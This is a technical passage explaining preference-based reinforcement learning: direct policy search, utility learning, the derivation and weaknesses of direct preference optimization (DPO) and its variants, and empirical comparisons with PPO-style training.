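In 2013, Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared learning methods on a task with real policies, treating the simulated chemotherapy patients, using Fürnkranz and colleagues' comparison rule. They gave each method 5,000 simulated treatments, tested its policy on 300 new patients and repeated the process 100 times. The table shows the share of patients who died.

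| Method | Learned from | Died within 6 months | Died within 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best constant dose | – | 31.8% | 76.6% |
| SARSA(λ) | Rewards | 33.7% | 75.5% |
| Evolution strategy | Rewards | 28.3% | 72.4% |
| Preference-based policy iteration | Comparisons | 25.9% | 69.5% |
| Evolution strategy | Comparisons | 20.9% | 71.1% |

The two evolution strategies are the best pair to compare because they differ mainly in the feedback. The one that used comparisons had fewer deaths, clearly at six months and barely at twelve. But the comparison rule puts survival first, while the rewards trade it off against tumour size and toxicity, so we would expect a policy learned from the comparisons to lead to fewer deaths. The table is therefore better evidence about the effect of the objective than about the effect of the kind of feedback.

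It also makes a rare comparison between policy search and policy iteration with a preference model, and evaluates both with the same rule. Policy search did better at six months and slightly worse at twelve. However, policy search could choose any dose, while policy iteration could choose from only four, so this small result doesn't isolate the effect of the approach.

The 2014 experiment used different simulation settings, and at most about a fifth of the patients survived. With so many deaths, many comparisons are uninformative, because two treatments that both end in death are incomparable. If 80% of patients die, both treatments end in death in 64% of pairs. Even so, with fewer than 4,000 training treatments, more patients survived under the comparison-based methods than under the reward-based ones.

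When Busa-Fekete and colleagues made the simulated disease less deadly, the comparison-based methods had the best survival of all, but their total reward was no better than that of constant or random doses. They took this as a sign that the rewards do not express the real objective. The result certainly shows that the rewards and the comparison rule favour different treatments, but the experiment involved no doctors, so it can't show which of the two a doctor would endorse.

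### What each new policy costs

All these races used a program as the judge, so comparisons took almost no effort once the runs existed. With seven candidates and 100 runs of each, a generation can involve 210,000 comparisons. A human judge could compare each run with only one run of each rival, which would keep the guaranteed confidence interval just as narrow but still require 2,100 comparisons.

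The next generation then needs new comparisons. As Wirth and colleagues point out, policy ranking can't reuse old ones, because a win for one policy over another provides no evidence about a third policy that has just appeared. Suppose each generation has seven candidates, which form 21 pairs, and a person compares only ten pairs of runs for each pair of policies. That makes 210 comparisons per generation and 6,300 over 30 generations. Christiano and colleagues needed 700 for each of their simulated robots.

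The posterior over policies avoids this problem because Wilson and colleagues' formula gives the probability of every past answer under any new θ, so all the old comparisons remain useful. Its drawback is the amount of simulation it requires.

| Method | When a new policy appears | Main cost besides comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility function | The function scores its runs | Finding a policy that maximizes the utility |
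| Preference-based policy iteration | The judge compares actions again, followed by the new policy | Complete runs from many sampled states |
| Posterior over policies | Old comparisons determine its probability | Simulating each candidate from the start of every past question |
| Policy ranking | The judge compares its runs with its rivals' | Repeated runs of every candidate |

Busa-Fekete and colleagues recognized that a human judge could be too expensive, and suggested training a model to imitate the judge and answer some of the questions. This would reintroduce the surrogate that direct search was meant to avoid.

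Wirth and colleagues favour utility functions in their 2017 survey, mainly because these generalize from the comparisons to new behaviour. They recommend reward-based utilities in particular for tasks without a well-defined family of policies. With a reward-based utility, an agent can use standard reinforcement learning, which exploits the order of events within a run and can learn from old runs, whereas direct search treats each run as a whole. But they also write that direct search can obtain good results because it is simple, and that errors in a fitted utility can mislead the policy. They say policy ranking is the only surveyed method that can handle incomparable runs, though it does so by treating them as ties.

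Wirth and colleagues' survey does not rank the approaches by experiment. They write that a satisfactory comparison was not possible because researchers had altered the standard tasks in different ways, for example by adding noise or changing the features. Even when two papers used the same task, their results were usually not directly comparable. This applies to the pole-balancing figures given earlier, where a method with a learned utility needed far fewer comparisons than Wilson and colleagues' method. The utility-based method also had well-chosen features and many sampled steps to learn from, so the utility function may explain only part of the difference. The survey's case for utilities is therefore based on how the methods work, which is a good reason to expect them to need fewer comparisons but does not show how many fewer.

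### What theory guarantees

Mathematical results on the number of comparisons support the same conclusion. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) covers the simpler problem of finding the best of K fixed options, without states or trajectories. If nothing is known about how the win rates relate, the algorithms it describes for finding the top few options need a number of comparisons that grows with K². They may have to estimate nearly every pairwise win rate, and there are 45 of these for ten options and 4,950 for a hundred. Assuming a utility function relates the win rates, so each comparison also gives information about other pairs.

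Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved what they believe to be the first regret guarantee for sequential tasks. Regret is the total utility the agent loses during learning by not yet following the best policy. Their algorithm keeps a posterior over the transition dynamics and the utility of each step. In each round it draws two models from the posterior, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies and receives a judgement of which run was better. They proved that the average regret per run approaches zero as the number of runs grows.

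The proof assumes that the task has finitely many states and actions and a fixed length, that the utility of a run is the sum of the utilities of its steps, and that the probability of preferring a run rises linearly with its utility advantage. The Bradley-Terry model does not satisfy the last assumption. Since the result is asymptotic, it does not indicate how well the agent will do after a few dozen comparisons.

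Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound for a finite number of comparisons, and it allows infinitely many states. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on how reliable the judge is, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after about

C × H³ × log N / ε² comparisons.

H is the number of steps in a run, and N measures how many utility functions and Q-functions the algorithm has to consider. Total utility lies between 0 and 1. The coverability C measures how much the policies can differ in the states and actions they reach. C is small if a single distribution over states and actions gives reasonable weight to everything that any policy is likely to visit. In a finite task it can't exceed the number of state-action pairs. Halving ε quadruples the number of comparisons, and doubling the length of the runs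 multiplies it by eight if nothing else changes.

This result assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the judge exactly and that the functions under consideration include the true utility and Q-function, or close approximations. Applying the Bellman equation to any function in this set must also produce something close to a function in the set. In each round, the algorithm must solve an optimization problem that is impractical for large tasks, so the bound covers the information needed but not the computing time.

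When feedback covers only a whole run, an algorithm that fits a reward function and only then plans its exploration can get stuck where its runs reveal nothing new. In the worst case, it never finds a good policy. Chen and colleagues proved this for numerical scores of complete runs, which contain more information than comparisons. Their own algorithm avoids the problem by choosing the reward function and the Q-function together, whereas most practical methods fit the reward separately.

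Second, in some tasks with only two steps and known dynamics, learning from whole-run scores takes exponentially more runs than learning from a score for each step. If the reward function has d parameters, the number of runs needed grows roughly with d² when each step is scored, but exponentially with d when only whole runs are scored, even to get within 0.1 of the best policy. These tasks must have enormous coverability, or they would contradict the general bound. Comparisons of whole runs would presumably face the same obstacle.

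Theory gives more support to learning a utility than to direct search, but under assumptions that a human judge is unlikely to meet exactly. Novoseller and colleagues prove their guarantees for algorithms that learn a utility, as do Chen and colleagues. For direct search, the theorem on policy races covers a single generation, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues left open whether the whole search converges. Wilson and colleagues offered only experimental evidence that their method converges. Nan and colleagues' 2026 result on exploration, described earlier, applies to methods that use a general preference model.

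### Borderline cases

A method's name does not always show which approach it takes. Akrour and colleagues called their 2011 system "preference-based policy learning" and described it as direct policy learning. Its evolutionary search varies the policies' parameters, much as Busa-Fekete and colleagues' method does, but it uses a fitted utility function to evaluate most of the candidates. By the 2017 criterion, the system learns a utility function because the comparisons determine one, regardless of how the algorithm then searches for a policy.

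Researchers disagree about how to classify the method Kupcsik and colleagues developed to teach a robot arm to hand over bottles. Wirth and colleagues list it under utility functions, because a Gaussian process assigns a score to each setting of the controller. Novoseller and colleagues list it with the methods that directly optimize policy parameters, alongside those of Wilson and Busa-Fekete. Both descriptions are accurate, since the function scores policies by their parameters. The method behaves like other utility methods in its use of comparisons, but it transfers to other environments as poorly as a policy does.

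Wilson and colleagues' method is the hardest to place. They describe the judge as having a hidden evaluation function, and their likelihood is the Gaussian one for utilities with

U(τ) = −D(τ, θ).

A run's utility is its closeness to what policy θ would do, so one could describe the method as learning a utility function whose parameters are those of a policy. It still makes sense to classify it as learning a policy, because estimating θ gives the policy directly and the algorithm never searches for behaviour that maximizes U.

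That shortcut can return a different policy from the one that maximizes the utility. Suppose the target policy turns left 60% of the time and right 40% of the time. A left turn is then closer on average to what the target does, so always turning left has a higher utility than following the target. The algorithm returns the mixed policy, while a method that fitted the same utility and then maximized it would always turn left. Direct preference optimization also links a utility to a policy's parameters, but its formula makes the policy the exact solution of a stated optimization problem.

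## Training a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model

Wirth and colleagues' formal objective for learning from comparisons involves only the policy, which should make preferred trajectories more probable than rejected ones. Their example loss depends on the transition dynamics and doesn't limit how strongly the policy favors preferred trajectories. On the three routes, the loss is lowest for a policy that always takes A, and would be even if every majority shrank to 51%.

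The dynamics are not a problem for language models, which write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new state is the text so far plus the latest token, so an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which the model can compute exactly. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) started from an objective that penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy, and worked out how to train on it using only comparisons.

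### Deriving the loss

Developers had usually trained language models on comparisons in two stages. They fitted a reward model r(x, y), which scores answer y to prompt x, and then trained the policy to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π, π_ref).

The average is over answers generated by the policy π. The reference policy π_ref is normally the model before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref.

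Direct preference optimization (DPO) begins by solving for the best policy. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π / π_ref) over the policy's answers, so we can rewrite the objective as

β ln Z(x) − β KL(π, π\*),

where

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

The normalizing constant Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy π now appears only in the KL divergence, which is zero if π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best policy.

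Researchers already knew this formula, but Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoided computing the sum by solving for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β ln( π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β ln Z(x) cancels:

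P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ( β ln( π\*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β ln( π\*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ) )

Here σ is the logistic function. The last step is to replace π\* with the policy being trained and minimize the sum of −ln P over the observed comparisons. This sum is an ordinary classification loss on a fixed dataset, and the model doesn't have to generate any answers during training.

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to the probability the policy currently gives to the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

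### The three routes again

We can check the derivation on the robot's three routes, using a reference policy that takes each route a third of the time. In the two-stage method, we apply the formula for π\* to the Bradley-Terry utilities fitted earlier.

With DPO, we fit the policy's probabilities directly. The reference probabilities are equal, so they cancel. The policy reproduces the 80% share for A over B if β ln(π(A) / π(B)) = ln 4, and the 70% share for B over C if β ln(π(B) / π(C)) = ln(7/3). If β is 1, A must be 4 times as probable as B, and B must be 7/3 times as probable as C, so the probabilities are 28/38, 7/38 and 3/38. If β is 0.5, both ratios are squared, and the policy puts more of its probability on A.

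| Route | Fitted utility | Probability, β = 1 | Implicit reward, β = 1 | Probability, β = 0.5 | Implicit reward, β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.23 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.18 | −0.59 | 0.06 | −0.87 |
| C | 0 | 0.08 | −1.44 | 0.01 | −1.72 |

The two-stage method gives exactly the same probabilities. When β is 1, the policy chooses A four times as often as B because the judges preferred A to B in that ratio.

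The best policy also depends on the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy takes C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each. With β at 1, the best policy takes A 47% of the time, B 12% and C 41%. It still takes C more than three times as often as B, although people preferred B to C, so it does not satisfy that comparison by Wirth and colleagues' definition. DPO requires only that the ratio of B's probability to C's be higher than it is under the reference policy.

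### The implicit reward

The quantity β ln(π / π_ref) is the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable. In the table, the implicit rewards differ from the fitted utilities by a constant, so the gaps between routes are the same. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be put into this form by subtracting an amount that depends only on the prompt. This subtraction changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the best policy.

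A model trained with DPO can therefore score answers that nobody has judged. It can also score single tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed this in *From r to Q* with a summary of a post about a job offer. In the summary, they changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The implicit reward identified the incorrect tokens and changed little elsewhere, although the training data had compared only whole summaries. This suggests that DPO can solve some of the credit assignment problem, but the example was hand-picked.

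The same researchers tested beam search, which keeps several promising partial answers as the model writes. They showed that searching for a DPO-trained model's most probable answer is equivalent to searching for the one with the highest reward after the penalty. Keeping five partial answers improved win rates by 10–15%, but keeping more made the answers much longer and worse. A search can therefore go wrong because of errors in an implicit reward, just as it can with an explicit one.

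### Which of the three approaches is it?

By the 2017 criterion, DPO learns a policy, because it fits only the policy's parameters to the comparisons. But its loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, so it still assumes that every answer has a utility. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO doesn't rely on a reward model to generalize to the answers the policy generates, but still replaces pairwise preferences with a score for each answer.

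Policy ranking doesn't need that assumption. When preferences among the three routes form a cycle, each route beats one of the others, so policy ranking treats all three as tied. DPO, with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, chooses C 43% of the time and A and B 29% each. Fitting utilities first would give the same probabilities, so DPO has the same problem with cycles as that approach.

However, DPO avoids the main weaknesses that *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) finds in the older direct methods. It doesn't need the distance function that Wilson and colleagues' method requires. Unlike policy ranking, it can also compute the loss of any new policy on old comparisons, because it keeps the utility assumption, which links each comparison to every policy. DPO is best described as learning a policy under the assumptions of a utility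 method.

### Why the derivation suits text

The derivation treats a whole answer as one action. Rafailov and colleagues showed in their 2024 paper that it also works token by token. If the next state is certain, the best policy satisfies

β ln( π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s),

where the value function V\* includes the cost of the penalty. When we add this up over an answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. That value is the same for both answers, so it cancels just as Z(x) did.

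This requires that the environment is deterministic and that both runs start in the same state and continue to the end. Two answers to the same prompt meet all three conditions, but short clips of a robot often meet none.

Random outcomes can cause serious errors. Suppose a robot can take a safe route worth 0 or a shortcut worth 3 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The shortcut is worth −2.2 on average, so with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the best policy takes the shortcut 10% of the time.

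Now suppose people compare one run on each route and judge by the outcomes, following the Bradley-Terry model. They prefer the shortcut 95% of the time when it goes well and almost never when it goes badly, so they prefer it in 57% of comparisons. DPO fits this percentage, so the robot takes the shortcut 57% of the time. If we instead fit a utility function to the outcomes, reinforcement learning averages the utilities of the shortcut's two outcomes, and this average shows that the shortcut is a bad choice.

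The error arises because the formula for π\* assumes that the policy can choose any distribution over trajectories. For the shortcut, the policy would have to make the good outcome more likely, which no policy can do. We can still compute the loss, because the transition probabilities cancel from the ratio of π to π_ref, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake.

This problem can arise when a language model's trajectory includes text the model did not write, such as a user's reply or a web page. Rafailov and colleagues suggest applying DPO to conversations and web browsing, but their proof covers only deterministic transitions.

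### Replacing the reward with a Q-function

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, removed the reward model in a way that allows for chance. Normally, an algorithm fits a reward function and uses the Bellman equation to compute a Q-function from it. They rearranged the equation to recover the reward from the Q-function:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ V(s′) ]

The average is over the possible next states. In the earlier junction example, that average was −2.3 for turning left. If turning left has a Q-value of −3.3 and there is no discounting, its reward must be −3.3 + 2.3 = −1.

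The algorithm puts these recovered rewards into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the Q-function until it predicts the comparisons. The algorithm also has to keep improving the policy, because a Q-function that fits the comparisons may be the Q-function of a poor policy. Alternating between these two steps is still reinforcement learning, unlike DPO, which solves a single classification problem.

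Comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine the level of the rewards, because adding 1 to every reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. But with γ at 0.99 and no fixed end to the task, it raises every Q-value by 100. The Q-values could therefore keep rising indefinitely, so Hejna and Sadigh add a penalty on large recovered rewards.

On simulated control and robotics tasks, including some with human comparisons, the method was competitive with more complicated reward models, and its results varied less between runs. It reduces to DPO when the problem has a single action, such as choosing a whole answer. By the 2017 criterion, the method is closer to learning a utility function, since the Q-function scores every action and the policy follows from the scores.

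### Using regret instead of reward

Contrastive preference learning, by contrast, fits only a policy. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, adopted Knox and colleagues' account, in which people prefer the clip with less regret. The negative of a clip's regret is the sum of its optimal advantages, Q\* − V\*. If the objective includes a bonus of strength β for choosing actions at random, the best policy satisfies

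Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) = β ln π\*(a | s).

An action's advantage is thus proportional to the logarithm of its probability. Substituting this into the logistic formula gives

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ( Σ γ^t β ln π(aₜ | sₜ) over τ₁ − Σ γ^t β ln π(aₜ | sₜ) over τ₂ ).

The algorithm fits the policy to this formula by classification, as in DPO. It doesn't require knowledge of the dynamics, and the two clips can start in different states because regret already accounts for the starting state. The algorithm also needs no penalty to fix the level of the log-probabilities, because adding a constant to all of them would stop the probabilities from summing to 1.

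In the shortcut example, a judge who goes by regret prefers the safe route 90% of the time, whether or not the shortcut went well. The policy then takes the shortcut 10% of the time, which is correct. But this works only because the judge ignores luck. If people judge by outcomes, the policy takes the shortcut 57% of the time, as with DPO. The experiments on regret did not settle whether people judge by regret or by outcomes.

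Hejna and colleagues proved that their method finds the best policy given unlimited comparisons from a judge who chooses by regret. With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions that never appear in the data, so they describe versions of the method that discourage such policies. On simulated robot tasks with camera images as input, the method matched reinforcement-learning methods while training 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it beat them on five of six tasks. The 2025 paper *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* presents the method as a basis for newer work on safe policies.

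### When the judges agree completely

Azar and colleagues identified another weakness in DPO. When judgements are unanimous, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap is infinite, so DPO drives the rejected answer's probability towards zero, however large β is. The penalty for leaving the reference policy then no longer keeps the trained policy close to it.

Unanimous judgements are common in small samples. If people prefer route A to B 80% of the time, there is a 33% chance that five judgements will all favour A. If each pair has only one judgement, the data for each pair are always unanimous.

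Developers who train a separate reward model limit how closely it fits the data, so the rewards stay finite and the penalty still has an effect. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model, though stopping training early can help.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the policy's probability of beating a fixed opponent, minus the usual penalty. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as the standard objective with an answer's expected win rate as its reward. That reward lies between 0 and 1, so it can't outweigh the penalty without limit. For each comparison, the loss is

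( ln( π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred) ) − ln( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) − 1/(2β) )².

DPO's loss always falls as the gap between the two logarithms grows, but IPO's loss is lowest at a gap of 1/(2β). The next table shows the results of both methods on the three routes, with a uniform reference policy. IPO's opponent also picks routes uniformly. I chose the two values of β so that the methods give similar policies on the original data.

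| Method | Original shares: A, B, C | If everyone agrees on A, then B, then C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 93%, 6%, 1% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 92%, 6%, 1% | 96%, 3%, 0.1% |

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can meet IPO's fixed target exactly, with zero loss, and still favour the rejected answer. For example, with β at 0.1, the target gap is 5, which multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by 148. If the rejected answer was 1,000 times as probable as the preferred one under the reference policy, it would still be almost seven times as probable after training.

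IPO does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. Unlike Nash learning, it trains the policy against a fixed opponent, so it is not designed to find a policy that no other policy can beat. Azar and colleagues tested it only on small illustrative problems, where it did better than DPO.

### When preferred answers become less probable

DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's, so training can make both less probable. Suppose people compare only routes A and B and prefer A 80% of the time. A policy that takes A 80% of the time and B 20% has the same loss as one that takes A 20% of the time, B 5% and C 75%. Nobody has judged C, so its probability depends on how the network generalizes.

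The probability of preferred answers often falls during training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It also occurs in models that take images as input. *ACPO* (2026) reports that the implicit reward of preferred answers rose briefly and then declined under DPO, and proposes putting most of the training pressure on the rejected answers.

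Some decline in the probability of preferred answers is expected, because developers often create the reference policy by fine-tuning a model on those answers. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) point out that the average implicit reward of the reference policy's answers is −β KL(π_ref, π), which is negative as soon as the policy changes. If the reference policy's answers resemble the preferred ones, the preferred answers must become less probable on average. In an experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, the implicit reward of preferred answers fell when the researchers had fine-tuned the model first, but stayed above zero when they had not.

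However, fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues also found the effect in models that had not been fine-tuned beforehand, even when they trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement for the model to agree or disagree with. Across several pairs of answers and three models, the probability of the preferred token fell by between 21 and 96 percentage points. Some of these changes were harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but other spellings of "yes" became more likely. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability.

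In their explanation, a language model gives each token a score by multiplying the token's vector by a vector representing the text so far, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Suppose the token vectors differ in only one coordinate, which is 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training increases that coordinate in the vector for the text. An increase of 1 lowers the score of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 3, but raises that of "Yes" by 2. This makes "No" more probable relative to "Never", as intended, but it also makes "Yes" more probable relative to both.

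The danger is greatest when the preferred and rejected answers are similar. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes an example from the same research, in which Gemma-2B-it refused to explain how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency before DPO training, but could comply afterward.

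Razin and colleagues developed a score for how similar the model's internal representations of two answers are, and removed the most similar pairs from the training data. This prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards writing the preferred answers. Whether an update lowers a preferred answer's probability seems to depend on the data. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single update on one comparison worked as intended, but it also made similar answers more probable. The researchers suggest that this spillover could cause the decline in preferred answers' probability on larger datasets.

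### Changing the penalty

Filtering the data doesn't change the loss. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, traced part of the problem to the KL penalty. Let t be an answer's probability divided by its reference probability. Each answer contributes t ln t to the penalty, weighted by its reference probability. That contribution is lowest when t is about 0.37, rather than at 1, where the answer's probability matches the reference. The total over all possible answers is still lowest when the policy equals the reference policy, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

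DPO's data, however, contain only a few answers to each prompt. Pipano and colleagues proved that a penalty covering only those answers leads to the same loss. With that penalty, the best policy gives every answer in the data at most 37% of its reference probability if some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward. Such an answer probably exists, since there are so many answers outside the data.

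Their remedy, SquaredPO, replaces t ln t with ½(ln t)², which is lowest when t is 1. As a result, (ln t)/t replaces ln t in the loss. An answer that has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability counts as −23β instead of −2.3β, so the loss heavily penalizes letting a preferred answer fall that far. Because (ln t)/t peaks when t is about 2.7, raising a preferred answer beyond that point does not reduce the loss.

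They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's after one, two and four passes through the training data.

| Passes | SquaredPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred answers that became less probable in the first pass became even less probable in each of the next three, compared with only 4.21% under SquaredPO. Preferred answers still became less probable under SquaredPO, but by less, and the most extreme drops disappeared.

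SquaredPO clearly prevented the damage from long training, but it hardly improved on the original model. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so it may be able to do better. They proved that moving the lowest point of the penalty to at least 1 is necessary to prevent the decline, but not that it is sufficient.

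## Reward models and direct optimization compared

In the three-route example, DPO gave the same policy as the two-stage method, which fits a reward model and then trains the policy to maximize it. That example had plenty of judgements of every pair, a policy that could assign any probabilities to the routes, and an exact solution. Language model training rarely meets any of these conditions, and when researchers train the same model both ways, the results usually differ.

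### Why the results should match

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that the two methods have the same best solution under three idealized conditions. The reward model and the policy must be able to express the same set of reward functions, the network must be able to represent the best policy, and training must find the exact optimum. The result holds regardless of how many comparisons there are or which answers they cover.

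A reward model also adds no information about what people want beyond the comparisons it was trained on, however many new answers it scores. On this view, the extra stage can only make the result worse.

In practice, the equality can fail for several reasons. The networks may be too limited to represent the right reward or the best policy. The comparisons are finite and may include few good answers. The two-stage method trains on answers the policy has just generated, whereas DPO uses a fixed dataset. Neither training procedure reaches the exact optimum.

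### Separating the judge from the answers

He, Guo and colleagues point out in *Ultra-DPO* (2026) that DPO and the two-stage method differ in two ways. DPO trains on people's judgements of answers in a fixed dataset, while the two-stage method trains on a reward model's judgements of newly generated answers. Comparing their performance alone therefore can't show which difference matters.

Other methods combine the same components differently. In online DPO, the current policy writes several answers to a prompt, a judge (often a reward model) picks a better and a worse one, and the policy trains on that pair with the DPO loss. Iterative DPO does this in rounds. Distilled DPO, one of the methods in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (He et al., 2026), trains a separate reward model but generates no new answers. It then trains the policy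 so that the policy's implicit reward matches the reward model's outputs on the existing data. The paper's own method, Ultra-DPO, generates new answers and scores them with the policy's implicit reward.

| Source of the judgements | Fixed answers | Fresh answers from the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | DPO | New comparisons collected during training |
| A separate reward model | Distilled DPO | Online DPO, PPO, GRPO |
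| The policy's implicit reward | – | Ultra-DPO, alongside DPO on people's comparisons |

PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are reinforcement-learning algorithms for the second stage. PPO trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with those of the others.

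### The first comparisons

By early 2024, DPO led many academic benchmarks, while the best-known commercial systems used PPO. To find out why, Xu, Fu and colleagues tested both methods on two dialogue datasets and two sets of programming problems (*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, 2024).

| Task and model | Measure | Before | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
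| HH-RLHF dialogue, Llama 2 7B | Score from an outside reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF dialogue, Llama 2 7B | Safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF dialogue, Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness, relative to a released model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems, Code Llama 34B | Solved within 5 attempts | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, Code Llama 34B | Solved with 10 submissions picked from 1,000 attempts | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

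On the HH-RLHF dialogues, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30% of the time, with the rest tied. PPO's lead was smaller over iterative DPO, which trains on newly generated answers: GPT-4 preferred PPO 36% of the time and iterative DPO 28%. Training on new answers therefore seems to explain some of PPO's lead over DPO in dialogue, but not all of it.

The programming results are more striking, but they are not evidence about learned rewards, because the reward came from running each solution on test cases. PPO received a reward of 10 if the solution passed them all and 0 otherwise. On APPS, iterative DPO learned from pairs labelled by the same tests and still ended up worse than the model it started from. The difference there comes from how the two algorithms use nearly perfect feedback.

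Xu and colleagues also showed how much PPO's performance depends on tuning. Their first version cut the success rate on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the estimated advantages, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference policy raised the rate to 44.4%. Had they tested only the first version, iterative DPO would have looked better than PPO.

In a broader test, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, 2024) trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model, with each method on the same comparisons from five datasets. PPO's average score over 11 benchmarks was higher than DPO's for every dataset, but by only 0.7 points overall. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

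The choice of data mattered much more. Under DPO alone, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, and DPO on the best dataset beat PPO on any of the other four datasets tested with both methods. A better reward model also had little effect on the policy's overall score. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, the gain from using it to pick the best of several answers rose from 5.8 to 10.3 points. The score of the policy trained with it rose from 62.2 to 62.8, although its score on school mathematics problems rose by five points.

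### What fresh answers contribute

DPO's loss does not determine the probabilities of answers that appear in no comparison. Xu and colleagues give an extreme example with three possible answers. The reference policy produces the first two half the time each and never produces the third, and the only comparison ranks the first above the second. A policy that produces the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time has the lowest possible DPO loss. Reinforcement learning cannot produce that policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer the reference policy never produces.

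A real language model gives every answer some probability, and without a zero probability the two methods would again have the same exact solutions. But reinforcement learning calculates the penalty on answers the policy writes, so the penalty rises if the policy drifts towards unfamiliar answers. In a small experiment with eight prompts and eight answers, both DPO and the learned reward overrated some answers outside the data. DPO raised the probability of one of these from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such probabilities low.

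Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the fullest test of fresh sampling in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the same algorithm, with the IPO loss, for online and offline training. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled four public datasets in place of human raters. The offline policies, with 770 million parameters, trained directly on those labels. The online policies trained on their own fresh answers, judged by a 770-million-parameter preference model trained on the same labels.

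Online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so poor tuning of the offline method does not explain the gap. Both methods eventually over-optimized.

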